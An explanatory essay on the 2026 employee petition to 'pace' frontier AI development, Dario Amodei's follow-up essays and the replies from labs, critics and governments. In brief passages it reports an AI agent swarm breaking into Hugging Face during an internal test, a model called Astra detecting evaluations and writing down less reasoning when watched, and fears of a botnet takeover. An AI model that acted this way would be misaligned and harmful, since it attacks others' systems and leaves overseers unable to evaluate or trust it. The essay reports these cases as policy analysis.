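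In 2023 Krakovna's signature had stood out because she worked at DeepMind. By the evening of 28 July 2026, a count that Mowshowitz reprinted listed 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (2%). The shares were small, but the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By the start of August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing; it was by then part of SpaceX, whose head, Musk, had been among the best-known signatories of the pause letter.

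Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to pace it. FLI had quoted very similar words from OpenAI in the pause letter and replied that the point had come. Three years later OpenAI still placed that point in the future, but now offered to help build the tools.

### From "pause" to "pace"

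Replacing "pause" with "pace" changes the speed that a slowdown is measured against. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He compared pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn it off. Dean Ball, who had signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

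FLI wanted laboratories to slow down from their pace at the time, while Ball wants to limit a faster pace that they may soon be able to reach. A company can agree to Ball's proposal without giving up anything it has now, which probably helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did. The proposal also depends on a forecast. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expected fully automated research to bring an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, when it had previously taken three to six months. If nothing like this happens, the proposal will have little to slow down.

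The employees did not say how fast is too fast, or who would decide. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". FLI had the same problem with "more powerful than GPT-4", even though that threshold named a specific model.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined in turn three claims implicit in the petition: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building an option to slow down is a good response. They were uncertain enough about these claims to want only policies that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. Mowshowitz had made a similar argument for the six-month pause, as practice for later that would sacrifice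 little. The argument suits the petition better than it suited the pause, because governments can build tools for a slowdown without any company having to stop first.

Later signatories seem to have agreed with their text more than the pause letter's signatories did. Vardi signed the pause letter but rejected almost every line of it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* as written, but he thought its tone too cheerful because he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%. He also found "address emerging risks" vague, and would have used the time gained for independent audits and research into what happens inside models.

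News coverage dropped the careful wording. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported in its opening that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Much of the 2023 coverage had also left out FLI's limits. Mowshowitz noticed that many opponents ignored the distinction too, and so did some people who wanted more than the petition asked for.

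### People who wanted a pause at once

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their own scientists had called for "a pause button" and that the time to press it had come. He reminded each company that it had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic had made its promise in 2023 and dropped it in February. His case against OpenAI was stronger. In 2025 it had promised to halt development at the "critical" level until strong safeguards were in place, and it had just conceded that Astra might have reached that level. But Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause.

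Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought it irrational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on more capable models. He argued that if the danger is great enough, a company gains by stopping alone, and every company that stops makes it easier for the next. He therefore disagreed with Axios and many others, who had described the laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. He admitted that his conclusion depends on how large the danger is.

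Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. He sorted the objections to an immediate pause into three: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to delay, and AI will not become powerful enough to need a pause. Hinton, Ng and LeCun had made all three in 2023, though LeCun's version was about how far away such systems were. The break-in at Hugging Face bears mainly on the third, because loss of control is much harder to call hypothetical once it has happened to a company that was trying to prevent it.

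This makes it hard to tell how much the new wording achieved. Jasmine Sun, also on ChinaTalk, said that journalists had long treated warnings about AI as speculative, and that a real attack on a company had changed their minds when talk of extinction had not. Lambert was less impressed because he was not surprised that a model told to hack did so. If Sun is right, a petition asking for more might also have done well in late July 2026. But company heads who sign a request for tools might not sign a request to stop, even after such an attack.

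### Amodei's essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more than the employees had. He wrote on 12 September that companies must now slow how fast they improve their models. Earlier that year he had called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He said he had changed his view because AI had been greatly speeding up the development of the next AI since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

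Under Amodei's three-step plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* (a Czech report on the essay) reports that the evaluators would get a desk, a pass and a company laptop, and could publish their findings without the company editing them. It also reports that a model that could, for example, escape ordinary containment would have to pass a certification before its developer went further, and that Amodei asked the government for an exemption from competition law because rivals who agree on such limits might break it.

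Amodei stated that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause letter had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would spend the time on running the companies' operations better, on alignment, on understanding how models work inside, and on testing.

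Belrose had made a similar argument in 2023, and it is a good one about alignment research but much weaker about everything else in the letter. FLI had said the time was for shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators, none of which needed a model capable of deception. Amodei's own first two steps are outside evaluators and common standards. The companies could have started on both in 2023, which would have left him with less to build in a hurry. He also wants time for the public to deliberate, which would have been useful three years earlier too.

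### The replies

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The next day he said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Hassabis, who had told his biographer that a six-month moratorium would not help, said the essay pointed to the right path and recommended his own proposal for an industry standards body. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* contrasted this agreement with 2023, when many industry leaders had opposed a pause.

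Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*). This is almost the reverse of what the letter he signed in 2023 proposed, which was to stop training and leave products alone. Holding back capabilities from the public would also not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents broke in during an internal test. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly noted that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

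Some critics thought the companies were asking for power. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim, said that a handful of laboratories could not solve safety behind closed doors, and asked to join Anthropic's evaluators. The investor David Sacks asked why the companies needed the government, since they could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Sacks was accusing them of bad faith, but Irving had said nearly the same thing in earnest.

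In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote but objected to who would be in charge. Amodei had compared his evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that without the threat of large fines the arrangement would be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and its captured auditor, Arthur Andersen. He had also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for those employees' jobs, and that if they earned the same, the money would come from investors in the industry they were supposed to check.

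His objection is strong, and it repeats in more detail what Aguirre had said about scaling policies in 2023. Evaluators who can publish freely would still be an improvement on 2023, because outsiders could learn that a company had broken its word even if they could not stop it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example of how little that may achieve. The researchers who tested Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it.

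The governments whose help Amodei wanted were unenthusiastic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quoted Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. In 2023 the companies had said a pause was impossible without governments. Now several of the companies wanted a slower pace, and the American and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were the obstacle. Later that month, however, the two governments agreed to talk to each other about AI.

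In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. By then outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Amodei still considered pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because in his view authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely.

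Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed much of the legislation on 2 December. He agreed that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. He disagreed with the underlying belief that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that a leading company can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz replied that such a company also makes them move faster towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if its best practice is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Unless Congress acts on his proposals, Anthropic itself would decide whether it could.
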